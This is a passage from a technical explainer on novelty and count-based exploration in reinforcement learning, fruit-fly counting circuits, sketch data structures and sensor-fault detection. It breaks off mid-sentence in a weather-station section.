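Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the exact count with a pseudo-count. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a density model gives a screen, and $\rho'$ the probability it gives the same screen after training on it once more. They asked which count would explain the change if the model were simply counting. If the screen had appeared $\hat N$ times among $\hat n$ screens, then

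$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

There are two equations and two unknowns. The first gives $\hat N = \hat n\rho$. Putting that into the second gives $\hat n\rho + 1 = \rho'(\hat n + 1)$, so $\hat n = (1-\rho')/(\rho'-\rho)$ and

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose a screen has appeared 4 times in 100, and the model's probability for it equals its observed frequency. Then $\rho$ is 0.04, and after one more appearance $\rho'$ is 5/101, or about 0.0495. The formula gives $\hat n = 100$ and $\hat N = 4$, which are the true total and the screen's true count.

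A model that generalises from one screen to another doesn't have to match any real table of counts. If it raises a screen's probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94, so the model behaves as if it had seen the screen about twice. If the probability rose from the same 0.02 to only 0.0201, the pseudo-count would be about 196.

The probability of a whole image is tiny, so $1-\rho'$ is practically 1 and only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Bellemare and colleagues call the logarithm of this ratio the prediction gain:

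$$\text{PG} = \log\rho' - \log\rho, \qquad \hat N \approx \frac{1}{e^{\text{PG}} - 1}$$

For the rise from 0.02 to 0.03, this gives 1/(1.5 − 1) = 2, close to 1.94. Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density scores doesn't apply to these counts, because they depend only on the ratio of the two values.

The same quantities connect counting to an older idea, rewarding an agent for whatever its model learns most from. For suitable models, Bellemare and colleagues proved that the information gained from a screen is at most the prediction gain, which is at most $1/\hat N$. Kolter and Ng had shown in 2009 that no bonus kept below a multiple of $1/N$ can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour. In theory, therefore, rewarding immediate information gain produces too little exploration. Across 60 games, prediction gain started well, but the $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ bonus was ahead after 200 million frames.

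### Counting road crossings

Bellemare and colleagues tested whether pseudo-counts behave like counts in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They shrank each frame to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey. Their density model, CTS, predicted the probability of each pixel from up to four of its neighbours and multiplied these probabilities. The agent waited for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for 250,000, then did both again. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times.

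The pseudo-count for the top was almost zero at the first crossing. It then grew roughly in line with the real count and always stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. It also rose slightly during the second wait, when the chicken never reached the top, because the two kinds of screen have features in common. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between the pseudo-counts for the two positions was also wrong.

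Bellemare and colleagues' theorem on the ratio of pseudo-counts to real counts explains both errors. Let $\mu$ be the share of all frames that show a given screen, once that share has settled. The theorem requires two ratios to settle as well. The first, $a$, is the model's probability for the screen divided by the real share. The second, $b$, compares how much each of them rises after one more appearance: it is the model's rise divided by the real one, and it must settle above zero. The pseudo-count $\hat N$ and the real count $N$ then satisfy, in the long run,

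$$\frac{\hat N}{N} \;\to\; \frac{a\,(1-a\mu)}{b\,(1-\mu)}$$

If a model assigns a screen the right probability ($a = 1$), but that probability changes twice as much as the screen's real frequency ($b = 2$), the pseudo-count settles at half the real count. The theorem guarantees that the ratio of pseudo-count to real count settles at a fixed value for each screen, but that value can differ from 1 and vary between screens.

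The condition on $b$ is more demanding, since it requires the model's updates to shrink in proportion to $1/n$, as a running average's do. A model whose updates shrink more slowly can still reach the correct probabilities, but its pseudo-counts approach zero as a fraction of the real counts. The theorem also assumes that each screen's share of the observations converges. An agent that follows a fixed policy can meet this condition, but an exploring agent keeps changing what it sees.

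### Fifteen rooms instead of two

Montezuma's Revenge was notorious among Atari games because most agents scored close to zero on it. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, avoid a creature, pick up a key and go back to open a door. The first level has 24 such rooms. Bellemare and colleagues added this bonus to the game's own reward:

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N(x) + 0.01}}$$

The agent receives a bonus of 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with 2 for the same agent without it. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames.

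How well the bonus worked depended on the learning method. With the bonus, A3C, another standard agent, had an average score after 200 million frames of only 142.5 if losing a life ended an episode, and 1,127 if it did not. Still, across 60 games, the bonus reduced the number that A3C failed to learn from 15 to 10.

### Neural density models and hash codes

CTS is a crude model of images, so a better one might give better counts. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, tried a small version of PixelCNN. The theory requires a model that trains on every frame exactly once and in order, never lowers the probability of a frame it has just seen, and learns more and more slowly. Neural networks usually train on shuffled batches, can overshoot, and learned best here at a constant rate. The researchers trained the network frame by frame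 and forced the rest into the formula:

$$\hat N_n(x) = \left(\exp\!\left(\frac{0.1}{\sqrt n}\,\max\big(\text{PG}_n(x),\,0\big)\right) - 1\right)^{-1}$$

Negative gains count as zero, and the factor $0.1/\sqrt n$ makes the gain shrink as $n$ grows, which the network's constant learning rate would not do. This schedule was chosen because it gave the best scores, so the result is more a tuned bonus than an estimate of a real count.

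PixelCNN did better than CTS on 52 of 57 games. On Private Eye the score rose from 8,359 to 15,807, but on Montezuma's Revenge it fell from 3,706 to 2,514. Because the network never stopped adjusting to recent frames, some screens kept a small bonus indefinitely. The agent regularly returned to one side of a room with a torch, where there was nothing to collect.

Ostrovski and colleagues also found that the bonus alone achieved little on the hardest games. A standard agent updates the value of each state from its estimate for the next one, so a reward is slow to affect the values of earlier states, and a bonus may have faded before the agent learns how to reach it. Mixing the total reward from whole episodes into the updates speeds this up. On these games the mixing also helped little alone, but combining it with the bonus produced rapid progress.

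Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, kept ordinary counts and grouped similar screens together. Their method, SimHash, turns a screen into a list of numbers $g(s)$, multiplies it by a matrix $A$ of random numbers, and keeps only the signs:

$$\phi(s) = \operatorname{sgn}\big(A\,g(s)\big) \in \{-1,1\}^k$$

Each row of $A$ cuts the space of screens in two at random, and $\phi(s)$ records which side of each cut the screen is on. Similar screens usually get the same code and so share a counter. With $k = 3$ there are only eight codes, so very different rooms may share a count. If $k$ is large, small changes in the picture produce new codes, and the counts approach exact counts, which are useless here. Count sketches, which are related to the fruit-fly circuit in the next section, save memory by also letting different codes share counters.

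The agent's score also depends on the choice of $g$. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 0 with raw pixels, 75 with codes learned by an autoencoder, and 238 with a hand-designed summary of the screen. On Frostbite, the learned codes raised the score from 2,869 to 5,214. If $g$ groups screens by irrelevant parts of the picture, it can make a new screen look familiar, much as background plants made new species look familiar to the bird classifiers.

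### A screen that never repeats

Other methods reward the agent for prediction errors instead of using counts. The agent learns to predict the next screen, and a large error suggests that it is somewhere new. The standard objection is a thought experiment about a television showing static. The next frame of static is unpredictable, so the error never falls, and an agent rewarded for errors could stay in front of the television forever.

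Exact counts have the same weakness, because no frame of static ever repeats. A pseudo-count can grow, but perhaps very slowly. Suppose a density model treats each pixel of a 42-by-42 image separately and learns how often each of eight shades appears there. After $n$ frames of static, one more frame raises the probability of each of its shades by a factor of about $1 + 7/n$. Over all 1,764 pixels, the prediction gain is about $12{,}348/n$, so the pseudo-count is roughly $n/12{,}348$ once $n$ is large. After a million frames of static, it would be about 80.

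Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, kept the prediction error but changed what the agent has to predict. They gave one neural network random weights and never trained it. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output on the screens that the agent visits, and the bonus is its remaining error:

$$i(x) = \big\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\big\|^2$$

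The fixed network $f$ always gives the same output for the same screen, so the error contains no random part that learning cannot remove. The error should be small where the second network $\hat f$ has trained on many similar screens. In a test of this, $\hat f$ was trained on handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of that digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new ones.

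A version that predicted features of the next screen ran into the television problem. The Atari games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near the boundary between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it across. It kept going back and forth between the two rooms and scored 400 on average. The agent using random network distillation averaged 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Agents using this method often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one agent found all 24 and reached 17,500 points. Even without access to the game's score, agents using the bonus found more than half of the rooms.

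The agents still failed at the part of the level that required planning. The level has six doors but only four keys, and finishing it requires opening the two final doors. The player must therefore leave two easier doors shut, although opening them earns points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small, and agents saved them only by chance.

Once the agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach and survive, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and it keeps getting a bonus for them.

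Random network distillation is a flawed measure of experience. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that the method depends on a good choice of random weights, and that the second network can eventually generalise so well that the bonus disappears everywhere. The error also has no units, and no rule determines how fast it should fall with repeated visits. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses this by drawing the target outputs from a normal distribution, so that the decline of the bonus can be analysed. Its analysis assumes the targets for different screens are independent, which may not hold for similar screens.

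### Counting with coin flips

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to get actual counts out of a prediction task. Each time the agent visits a state, they flip a coin worth +1 or −1 and train a network to predict the result from the state. No network can predict a fair coin, so the best it can do is output the average of all the flips for that state. After one visit the average is +1 or −1. After many visits it is close to 0, and its typical size gives the count. If $c_i$ is the flip on visit $i$ and $z_n$ the average of $n$ flips, then

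$$\mathbb{E}[z_n^2] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n \mathbb{E}[c_i c_j] = \frac{n}{n^2} = \frac1n$$

The terms with $i \ne j$ average to zero because the flips are independent, and each of the $n$ remaining terms is 1.

One coin gives a very noisy estimate, so the agent flips several on each visit. Suppose it has visited a state three times, flipping four coins each time, with results (1, 1, −1, 1), (1, −1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). The averages for the four coins are 1/3, 1/3, −1 and 1/3. The mean of their squares is (4/3)/4 = 1/3, and the estimated count is the reciprocal, 3. Other flips could have given a different estimate, but the variance is inversely proportional to the number of coins.

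The method works with any kind of network and with ordinary batch training because it doesn't need a density. However, it can mistake a new state for a familiar one, because a network often outputs values near 0 for inputs unlike its training data, and here an output near 0 means a very large count. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a second, untrained random network, scaled so that a new state starts with a count of about 1.

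The researchers tested the counts in a maze of 42 by 42 squares. The agent saw the maze only as images, while the researchers recorded its true position. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip bonuses were close to the correct $1/\sqrt N$. PixelCNN gave places the agent had visited once the same bonus as places it had visited 25 times. Random network distillation's bonuses followed the right trend but were much more scattered, and they fell too fast at high counts.

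The more accurate counts did not always lead to better play. In the maze, the coin-flip agent performed about as well as the one using random network distillation, and did better once the researchers made the results of actions more random. It also did better on most of the simulated robot tasks, but on the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, the coin-flip, PixelCNN and random network distillation bonuses all performed similarly.

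### How much the bonus contributed

The published scores on Montezuma's Revenge seem to show steady progress, but they come from different agents and very different amounts of play:

| Source of the bonus | Reported by | Frames of play | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTS pseudo-count | Bellemare and colleagues | 100 million | 3,439 |
| Hash codes, hand-designed summary | Tang and colleagues | 200 million | 238 |
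| PixelCNN pseudo-count | Ostrovski and colleagues | 150 million | 2,514 |
| Random network distillation | Burda and colleagues | about 2 billion | 8,152 |

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested several bonuses on the same modern agent, Rainbow, for 200 million frames each. The old CTS pseudo-count reached about 5,000 points and matched the newer methods. A better agent had improved every method's original result. On five of the six hard exploration games, the bonuses did no better than taking occasional random actions. On easier games they usually didn't help, and the pseudo-count made the agent worse on every one except Seaquest. The comparison may understate how well random network distillation can work, because it left out techniques that Burda and colleagues had found important for that method.

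The bonus still explains the jump from 2 rooms to 15, because it was the only difference between the agents. But Ali Taïga and colleagues' results make it hard to attribute the later rise in scores to better measures of familiarity. Later systems built novelty estimates into larger designs. Go-Explore, for example, shrinks screens drastically and sorts them into bins, and Agent57 combines a novelty bonus with a planning horizon that it adjusts as it learns.

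### Count bonuses for language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, where exploration is also a problem. A model that keeps producing the kinds of answers that have already earned rewards learns little about the alternatives. Long answers almost never recur word for word, so exact counts are as useless for them as for screens.

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) applies a count bonus to training on human preferences, in which the model keeps producing new responses and learns from judgements of which are better. The bonus is larger for prompt-response pairs with lower counts. A coin-flip network estimates the counts because, according to the paper, pseudo-counts from a density model would be impractical in this setting.

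*Count Counts* (2025) applies a similar method to reasoning problems, where the reward usually depends only on the outcome. If a model fails at every attempt, such a reward doesn't distinguish one failed approach from another. The method feeds the model's internal representation of each token, roughly a word or part of a word, to a coin-flip network and adds the resulting bonus to the training signal, which encourages less familiar lines of reasoning. A nonsensical argument may be unfamiliar too, so the reward for correct answers has to outweigh the bonus.

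The representation determines what counts as a repeat. If it mostly reflects wording, a model could earn the bonus by rephrasing the same argument, but rephrasing would gain little if the representation reflects the argument's steps.

### When a low count should hold the agent back

An agent can also learn from a fixed set of records, such as past treatments in a hospital, without trying anything itself. This is offline reinforcement learning, and it calls for the opposite response to a low count. The two rules differ only in a sign:

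$$\text{exploring: } \hat R(x,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}} \qquad\qquad \text{cautious: } \hat R(x,a) - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}$$

Suppose treatment A has an average result of 5 over 100 recorded patients, and treatment B has an average of 6 over 4 patients. With $\beta = 4$, the exploring rule scores A at 5.4 and B at 8, so it chooses B. The cautious rule scores A at 4.6 and B at 4, so it chooses A.

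Caution is needed because averages over a few cases are often high by luck, and an agent that picks the highest average from many options will tend to pick a lucky one. In a game, the agent would try that option again and the average would fall. An agent learning from fixed records can't try it again, so the mistake goes uncorrected until the agent's choices affect real patients.

In offline learning, the count has to include the action as well as the situation. A hospital may have thousands of records of patients with certain symptoms but only three in which such a patient received a particular drug. Counting only the symptoms would make that drug look well supported by the data. The screen counts in Montezuma's Revenge also ignore the action, but this does little harm because an exploring agent can try the actions once it reaches the screen.

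A low count also doesn't mean that a screen is dangerous. With the sign reversed, the bonus that drew agents to the moving skull would keep them away from it, but only because such moments were rare. If the records came from reckless players, jumping over the skull would be familiar and the penalty would be small. The agent would then have to learn from the recorded rewards to avoid the skull.

The effects of a counting error also depend on how the agent uses the count. An exploring agent may miss a room if it overestimates a count, and wastes some visits if it underestimates one. For a cautious agent, an overestimate removes the penalty where there is little evidence, so the coin-flip network's tendency to give unfamiliar inputs an enormous count would be especially harmful. Lobel and colleagues' correction lowers that count to about 1, which keeps the full penalty of $\beta$.

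## A fruit-fly circuit that counts similar smells, and machines built the same way

A count sketch is a fixed table of counters from which a program can estimate how often any item has appeared. A list of items with a count beside each would be simpler, but it grows with every new item, and the items may be as large as videos. Dasgupta, Hattori and Navlakha (2022), in *A neural theory for counting memories*, argue that a circuit in the fruit fly's brain counts smells much as a count sketch counts items.

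The table has $k$ rows and $v$ columns, and every counter starts at zero. Each row has its own hash function, a rule that assigns any item to a column in a way that looks random but is always the same for the same item. When an item appears, the program adds 1 to its counter in each row. To estimate the count of an item $x$, it averages the same $k$ counters:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} C[i, h_i(x)]$$

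Here $h_i(x)$ is the item's column in row $i$, and $C$ is the table.

The paper's example has three rows. The hash functions send item $x_1$ to column 1 in the first row, column 2 in the second and column 5 in the third, so seeing $x_1$ adds 1 to each of those counters. Item $x_2$ appears once and uses three other counters. Item $x_3$ never appears, but it shares column 3 with $x_2$ in the second row, so its counters are 0, 1 and 0, and its estimated count is 1/3 instead of 0.

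Collisions like this cause larger errors when the other item is common. If $x_2$ had appeared 30 times, the estimate for the unseen $x_3$ would be 10. A Count-Min sketch, which *Hokusai* (2012) applies to data streams, takes the smallest of the counters instead of the average and would correctly give 0. Its estimates can still be too high but never too low, as *Count-min sketch with variable number of hash functions* (2023) notes. The standard count sketch, which *Sketch and Scale* (2020) describes, uses a second hash function to decide whether an item adds 1 or subtracts 1, so collisions tend to cancel out. Dasgupta and colleagues' version leaves out these plus and minus signs.

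All of these tables count only exact repeats. An ordinary hash function sends nearly identical inputs to unrelated columns, so a familiar song with a slight hiss would usually look new.

### Similar smells share neurons

The neural version replaces the table with $m = kv$ units, each connected to a single output neuron by a synapse whose strength can change. An input $x$, such as the activity of the smell receptors in a fly's antennae, first passes through a random projection. This means that each unit adds up its own random selection or weighting of the input's values, which gives $y = Mx$ for a fixed random matrix $M$. Only the $k$ units with the largest totals stay active, and the rest fall silent. The circuit then adds 1 to the weight $w_j$ of each active unit's synapse. To read out a count, the output neuron averages the weights of the active units:

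$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j z_j$$

where $z_j$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one.

Suppose four units are active for each smell, and a fly has smelled the same banana three times. The banana's four synapses then each have a weight of 3. A slightly riper banana might activate three of the same units and one that no earlier smell has activated, so its estimated count is (3 + 3 + 3 + 0)/4 = 2.25. Vinegar gets 0 if it shares none of the units. The estimate for the riper banana is a sensible measure of how much similar experience the fly has had, though it is wrong as a count of exact repeats.

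Similar inputs share units because a small change in the input changes each unit's total only a little, and most of the largest totals stay among the largest. A hash function with this property is called locality-sensitive. The property is easiest to calculate for the version that keeps only the sign of each random projection, which Tang and colleagues used to group game screens. If the angle between two inputs is $\theta$ in radians, they get the same sign with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$, and the same code of $K$ signs with probability

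$$\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^K$$

With 15 signs, two inputs share a code 46% of the time if they are 9 degrees apart, 21% at 18 degrees, and about 0.003% at 90 degrees.

A counter for such a code therefore depends on both the number of past inputs and their similarity to the new one. On average, 1,000 past inputs at 18 degrees from the new one add as much to its counter as 206 exact copies would. When inputs vary continuously, without clear boundaries, there may be no correct count to estimate. Dasgupta and colleagues show that the sketch then measures how densely past inputs cluster around the new one.

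### Counting up and fading out

Adding 1 at each repeat, which the paper calls a Hebbian rule, makes the output grow with familiarity. This works well for finding very common items, such as the most-watched videos. But an animal probably gains more from distinguishing a first encounter from a second than a 47th from a 48th. In recordings from many brain areas, responses also shrink with repetition more often than they grow.

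Dasgupta and colleagues therefore propose a second, anti-Hebbian rule. All weights start at 1, and each experience multiplies the active ones by the same factor:

$$w_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} w_j e^{-\beta} & \text{if unit } j \text{ is active} \\ w_j + \epsilon & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the factor $e^{-\beta}$ is one half, the output is 1 on the first encounter with a smell, 0.5 on the second, 0.25 on the third and 0.125 on the fourth. The gaps shrink quickly, so encounters after the third are hard to tell apart. The researchers call this a "1-2-3-many" sketch.

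The small increase $\epsilon$ lets unused synapses recover, so old smells slowly become novel again. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* explains why the two changes are unequal. Multiplying the active weights makes a smell familiar quickly, while the other smells have become only slightly more novel and so need only a small increase.

Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, gives another reason for weakening synapses. When inputs are correlated, weakening tends to suppress what they share and leave what is particular to each. He also explains why a network with a fixed number of synapses can recognize many more patterns than it can recall. Recalling a pattern across $N$ neurons takes about $N$ bits, but recognizing it takes about one bit, which records whether the pattern has appeared before. A network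 with a million synapses could therefore recall roughly a thousand patterns of a thousand bits each, or recognize roughly a million.

### How accurate the counts were

Dasgupta and colleagues simulated 10,000 units, 10 of which were active for each input. They drew long sequences in which some items were common and most were rare, then compared the strengthening circuit's estimates with the true counts. In a second test, they added noise of up to 15% by multiplying each query value by a random number between 0.85 and 1.15. The table gives the correlations between estimated and true counts.

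| Items | Number of items | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 1,000 | 0.935 | 0.880 |
| Recorded fly responses to odours | 62 | 0.836 | 0.821 |
| Handwritten digits | 180 | 0.817 | 0.769 |

The noise did little harm, but the researchers had first removed items until no two had a correlation of 0.80 or more. That left 62 of 110 odours and 180 of 10,000 digits. Lowering the limit to 0.70 raised the score for noisy odours from 0.821 to 0.880. The overlap that lets the circuit recognize a noisy banana odour also makes it add together the counts of different things that resemble each other, and the test left out most of the cases where this would matter. The score is also a correlation, which ignores scale, so estimates that were all twice the true count would score 1.

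With the weakening rule, the average output was 0.749 for new odours, 0.351 on the second encounter, 0.142 on the third and 0.040 after that. The four levels remained distinguishable with noise in all three collections.

The researchers also proved how large each circuit has to be if the items are nearly unrelated to one another. The strengthening circuit can estimate counts to within 1 if $k$ grows in proportion to the total number of observations, repeats included, and $m$ grows with its square. For the weakening circuit, with a failure probability of $\delta$, it is enough that

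$$k \ge 12\ln(2/\delta), \qquad m \ge 2kN$$

where $N$ is the number of distinct items. For 100 smells and a 5% chance of failure, that means 45 active units out of 9,000, however often the smells recur. Even then, the count read from the output may be one too high. The weakening circuit also needs more precise synapses, because it has to store ever smaller fractions.

### What recordings from flies show

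The fly has much of the required wiring. Fifty types of receptor neuron send signals about smells to 50 types of projection neuron, which connect to about 2,000 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain that stores memories of odours. Each Kenyon cell adds up the signals from roughly six types of projection neuron, apparently chosen at random. The Kenyon cells excite a large inhibitory neuron, which silences all but the most active 5% or so of them.

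Hattori and colleagues found in 2017 that one output neuron, MBON-α′3, responds strongly to a new odour and less with each repetition. Dopamine released in the neuron's part of the mushroom body weakens the synapses of the active Kenyon cells. Those results suggested a detector with two states, novel and familiar. Dasgupta and colleagues re-analysed recordings from 72 cells in 59 flies, each exposed ten times to the same odour. With the first response set to 1, the median responses to the next four exposures were 0.413, 0.193, 0.098 and 0.048. An exponential curve that falls to 44% of its previous value with each exposure fitted the medians almost perfectly.

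Responses to each of the first three exposures differed significantly from responses to every other exposure. Responses to the fourth did not differ significantly from those to the fifth or sixth, so the researchers count the fourth exposure onward as "many". That boundary depends partly on the amount of data, since the test of the fourth exposure against the fifth gave $p = 0.053$ and recordings from more cells might have separated them. Scaling each cell's responses by its first response also removes differences between cells that would still be present in the raw signal another neuron receives.

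Repeating one odour can't show whether the neuron keeps separate counts for several odours. Better evidence comes from Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues (2018), in *A neural data structure for novelty detection*, who used recordings in which flies became familiar with one odour and then smelled another. The more Kenyon cells the two odours were expected to share, the weaker the response to the second (correlation −0.94). There were only a few pairs, and the researchers calculated the Kenyon cells' activity from receptor data instead of recording it. The distance between the receptor responses predicted the novelty response nearly as well (correlation 0.91), so the result supports counting by similarity more than it supports counting through shared Kenyon cells.

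The fly's capacity is also uncertain. MBON-α′3 receives input from only about 350 Kenyon cells, of which about 20 are active for a given odour. With these numbers, the condition $m \ge 2kN$ holds for at most eight odours, though a circuit can work without meeting it. *Novelty detection in early olfactory processing of the honey bee, Apis mellifera* reports stronger responses to new odours at an earlier stage, the antennal lobe. That signal could come from a separate mechanism or travel back from the mushroom body.

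Researchers have observed the wiring, the weakening synapses and the fading response. The idea that the circuit works as a count sketch is an interpretation of those observations, and the claim that flies behave differently after one, two or three encounters is a prediction. Dasgupta and colleagues also suggest hypothetical ways for later neurons to turn the fading response into four separate signals.

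### A robot that got used to a corridor

Engineers had already built a familiarity detector from fading synapses. It imitated habituation, the decline in an animal's response to a repeated stimulus, which occurs in sea slugs, toads and humans. Habituation differs from fatigue because a change in the stimulus brings the response back. Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro (2000), in *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation*, gave a mobile robot 100 units arranged in a grid, each storing a typical pattern of readings from 16 sonar sensors. For each new reading, the program finds the unit with the closest pattern and moves that pattern a little towards the reading. It reports the strength $y$ of that unit's synapse as the novelty and then weakens the synapse according to

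$$\tau\frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha\,(y_0 - y) - S$$

Here $S$ is 1 while the unit responds, $y_0 = 1$ is the initial strength, and $\tau$ sets how fast the strength changes. With $\alpha = 1.05$, the strength falls from 1 towards $1 - 1/1.05$, or about 0.048. The program also weakens the synapses of the eight neighbouring units, but more slowly, so readings similar to familiar ones become partly familiar.

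The robot followed the wall of a corridor for 10 metres, and the researchers added up the novelty above the resting level. On the first run, while the robot was learning, the total was 9.17. After three learning runs it was 0.30. The walls became familiar quickly, but doorways took longer because the robot passed fewer of them. The researchers then opened a door, which raised the total to 1.44. After two more learning runs it was 0.01.

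Next they moved the trained robot to a similar corridor. The total novelty was 3.38, and the only especially strong response came at the first of two doors on the robot's right. The researchers inspected the doorway and found that it was set deeper into the wall than those in the first corridor. A filter trained in a large open area gave a total of 27.09 in this second corridor, so most of what the robot had learned in the first corridor carried over. In a wider corridor with walls of glass and smooth brick, the total was 9.68, about a third of the figure for a filter trained in the open area. A crack in the wall there produced no response, presumably because the first corridor had a similar one.

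The alarm at the deep doorway was explained afterwards, but opening the door was a planned test, and the filter passed it. The filter's main weakness is its fixed number of units. Once all 100 are in use, learning something new can overwrite an old pattern, or a new reading can be matched to a unit that has already habituated and so look normal.

### Counters for data streams

The same ideas are useful where data arrives too fast to store, as on a web server. A Bloom filter, a relative of the count sketch, records only whether an item has appeared, and a web crawler can use one to avoid indexing a page twice. The 2018 paper by Dasgupta and colleagues describes a version based on the fly circuit that gives graded novelty scores. If an earlier wine already activated one of the three units for "chardonnay", then chardonnay's novelty is 2/3. The paper reports that filters of this kind did better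 than earlier ones on several biological and computational datasets.

Luo and Shrivastava (2017), in *Arrays of (locality-sensitive) Count Estimators (ACE)*, built an anomaly detector from counters alone. It gives each record 50 codes of 15 random-projection signs, and each code selects one of 32,768 counters in its own array. The familiarity score of a record $q$ is the average of its 50 counters, and the expected score is

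$$\sum_i \left(1 - \frac{\theta_i}{\pi}\right)^{15}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $q$ and past record $i$. The program never has to compute these angles or keep the records. The arrays take up less than 4 MB however much data arrives, which is small enough for a processor's fast cache memory. Someone who still has a record can also remove it from the counts by subtracting 1 from each of its counters.

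Luo and Shrivastava compared ACE with 11 other detectors, each flagging records whose scores were more than one standard deviation from the average in the anomalous direction. The largest test used 596,853 records of simulated web traffic, of which 1,055 were anomalies. These are the results for ACE and three of the others:

| Detector | Records flagged | Anomalies found | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
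| ACE | 22,160 | 406 | 23 |
| Nearest neighbours | 15,432 | 365 | 1,484 |
| Local outlier factor | 13,260 | 523 | 1,814 |
| Connectivity-based outlier factor | 20,658 | 584 | 2,043 |

ACE was about 60 times faster than its fastest competitor. It was written in C++ and most of the others in Java, which may explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. Its accuracy was ordinary. It missed more than 60% of the anomalies, and only 1.8% of its alarms were correct, compared with 3.9% for the local outlier factor. On space-shuttle data it found 273 of 879 anomalies, while a nearest-neighbour method found 610. Luo and Shrivastava suggest passing the flagged records to a slower, more accurate detector. That would remove false alarms but could not recover the anomalies ACE missed.

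A detector that keeps counting while it runs also has trouble with anomalies that come in large numbers. If an attacker floods a server with nearly identical requests, each one raises the counters for the next, and the attack soon looks familiar. The web-traffic test provides little evidence about this, because its data was prepared with a limit on the number of records from such floods. *Isconna* (2021), a detector for streams of records about links in a network, looks at patterns in the stream as well as frequencies. It stores its figures in several Count-Min sketches that share hash functions, so each record goes to the same cells in all of them.

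## Telling a broken sensor from a changed world

On 16 July 2023, a rain gauge in an African weather network reported 523 mm of rain in one day. Oregon State University's *RainQC Job Manager Daily/Monthly Report Anomaly Reports* (2023), a guide to the network's automatic rain checks, gives this reading as an example of a possible fault. But a strangeness score would be high whether the gauge had broken or a record storm had passed over it, because the score only measures how much the reading differs from normal ones. A broken gauge should be repaired and its data kept out of the records, while a reading from a real storm of that size would be among the most valuable the network has.

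Deciding between the two means comparing them with each other:

$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid x)}{P(\text{storm}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{storm})}\times\frac{p(x\mid \text{fault})}{p(x\mid \text{storm})}$$

An engineer can learn almost nothing about any of the four quantities on the right from normal readings, and so needs other evidence. Suppose that, given only the 523 mm reading, a fault and a storm are equally likely. Suppose a storm that size would bring heavy rain to a station 25 km away half the time, while the chance of heavy rain there on the day of a fault is only 1 in 1,000. If the second station records heavy rain, a storm is then 500 times as likely as a fault. If it doesn't, a fault is only about twice as likely as a storm, because many storms are local.

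### Weather stations across Africa

The Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory (TAHMO) is a weather network that had more than 500 stations by 2020 and aims for 20,000, mostly at schools, where a teacher can clean them. In *Toward automated quality control for hydro-meteorological weather station data*, Dietterich and Tematelewo (2020) list the problems: dirt on the solar sensors, ants in the equipment, wasps in the wind sensor, blocked rain gauges and dead batteries. New kinds of failure occur often. Weather networks normally employ teams of meteorologists to review raw data, and Dietterich told Terra, an Oregon State University magazine, that his group wants networks to need fewer of them.

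The usual automatic checks are simple rules. A step test flags a reading that jumps too far from the last one, a flatline test flags a value that repeats too often, and a buddy test flags two identical sensors whose readings differ too much. These rules are easy to add but hard to maintain, and they mostly check each variable separately.

A probabilistic check compares how likely a reading would be if the sensor were working with how likely it would be if the sensor were broken. *Probabilistic Models for Anomaly Detection in Remote Sensor Data Streams* (Dereszynski and Dietterich, 2012) describes such models for field sensors in an Oregon research forest. Broken sensors are hard to model because bad readings are rare and sensors break in new ways. If the engineer instead treats every reading from a broken sensor as equally likely, the method only flags readings whose density under the working-sensor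 model falls below a threshold.

SENSOR-DX, the group's system for TAHMO, models the strangeness scores instead of the readings. It scores the data in many "views": one variable at one station, several variables at one station, one variable across stations, or one variable over several hours. Each view has a separate isolation forest for each 20-day block of 2019, trained on hourly summaries. The system scores data from early February 2020 with the forest from early February 2019 to avoid comparing different times of year. However, if that part of 2019 was unusually dry, ordinary rain in 2020 may look strange.

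The system then looks for the combination of working and broken sensors that best explains all the scores. Given the states in the previous hour, it weighs each combination by

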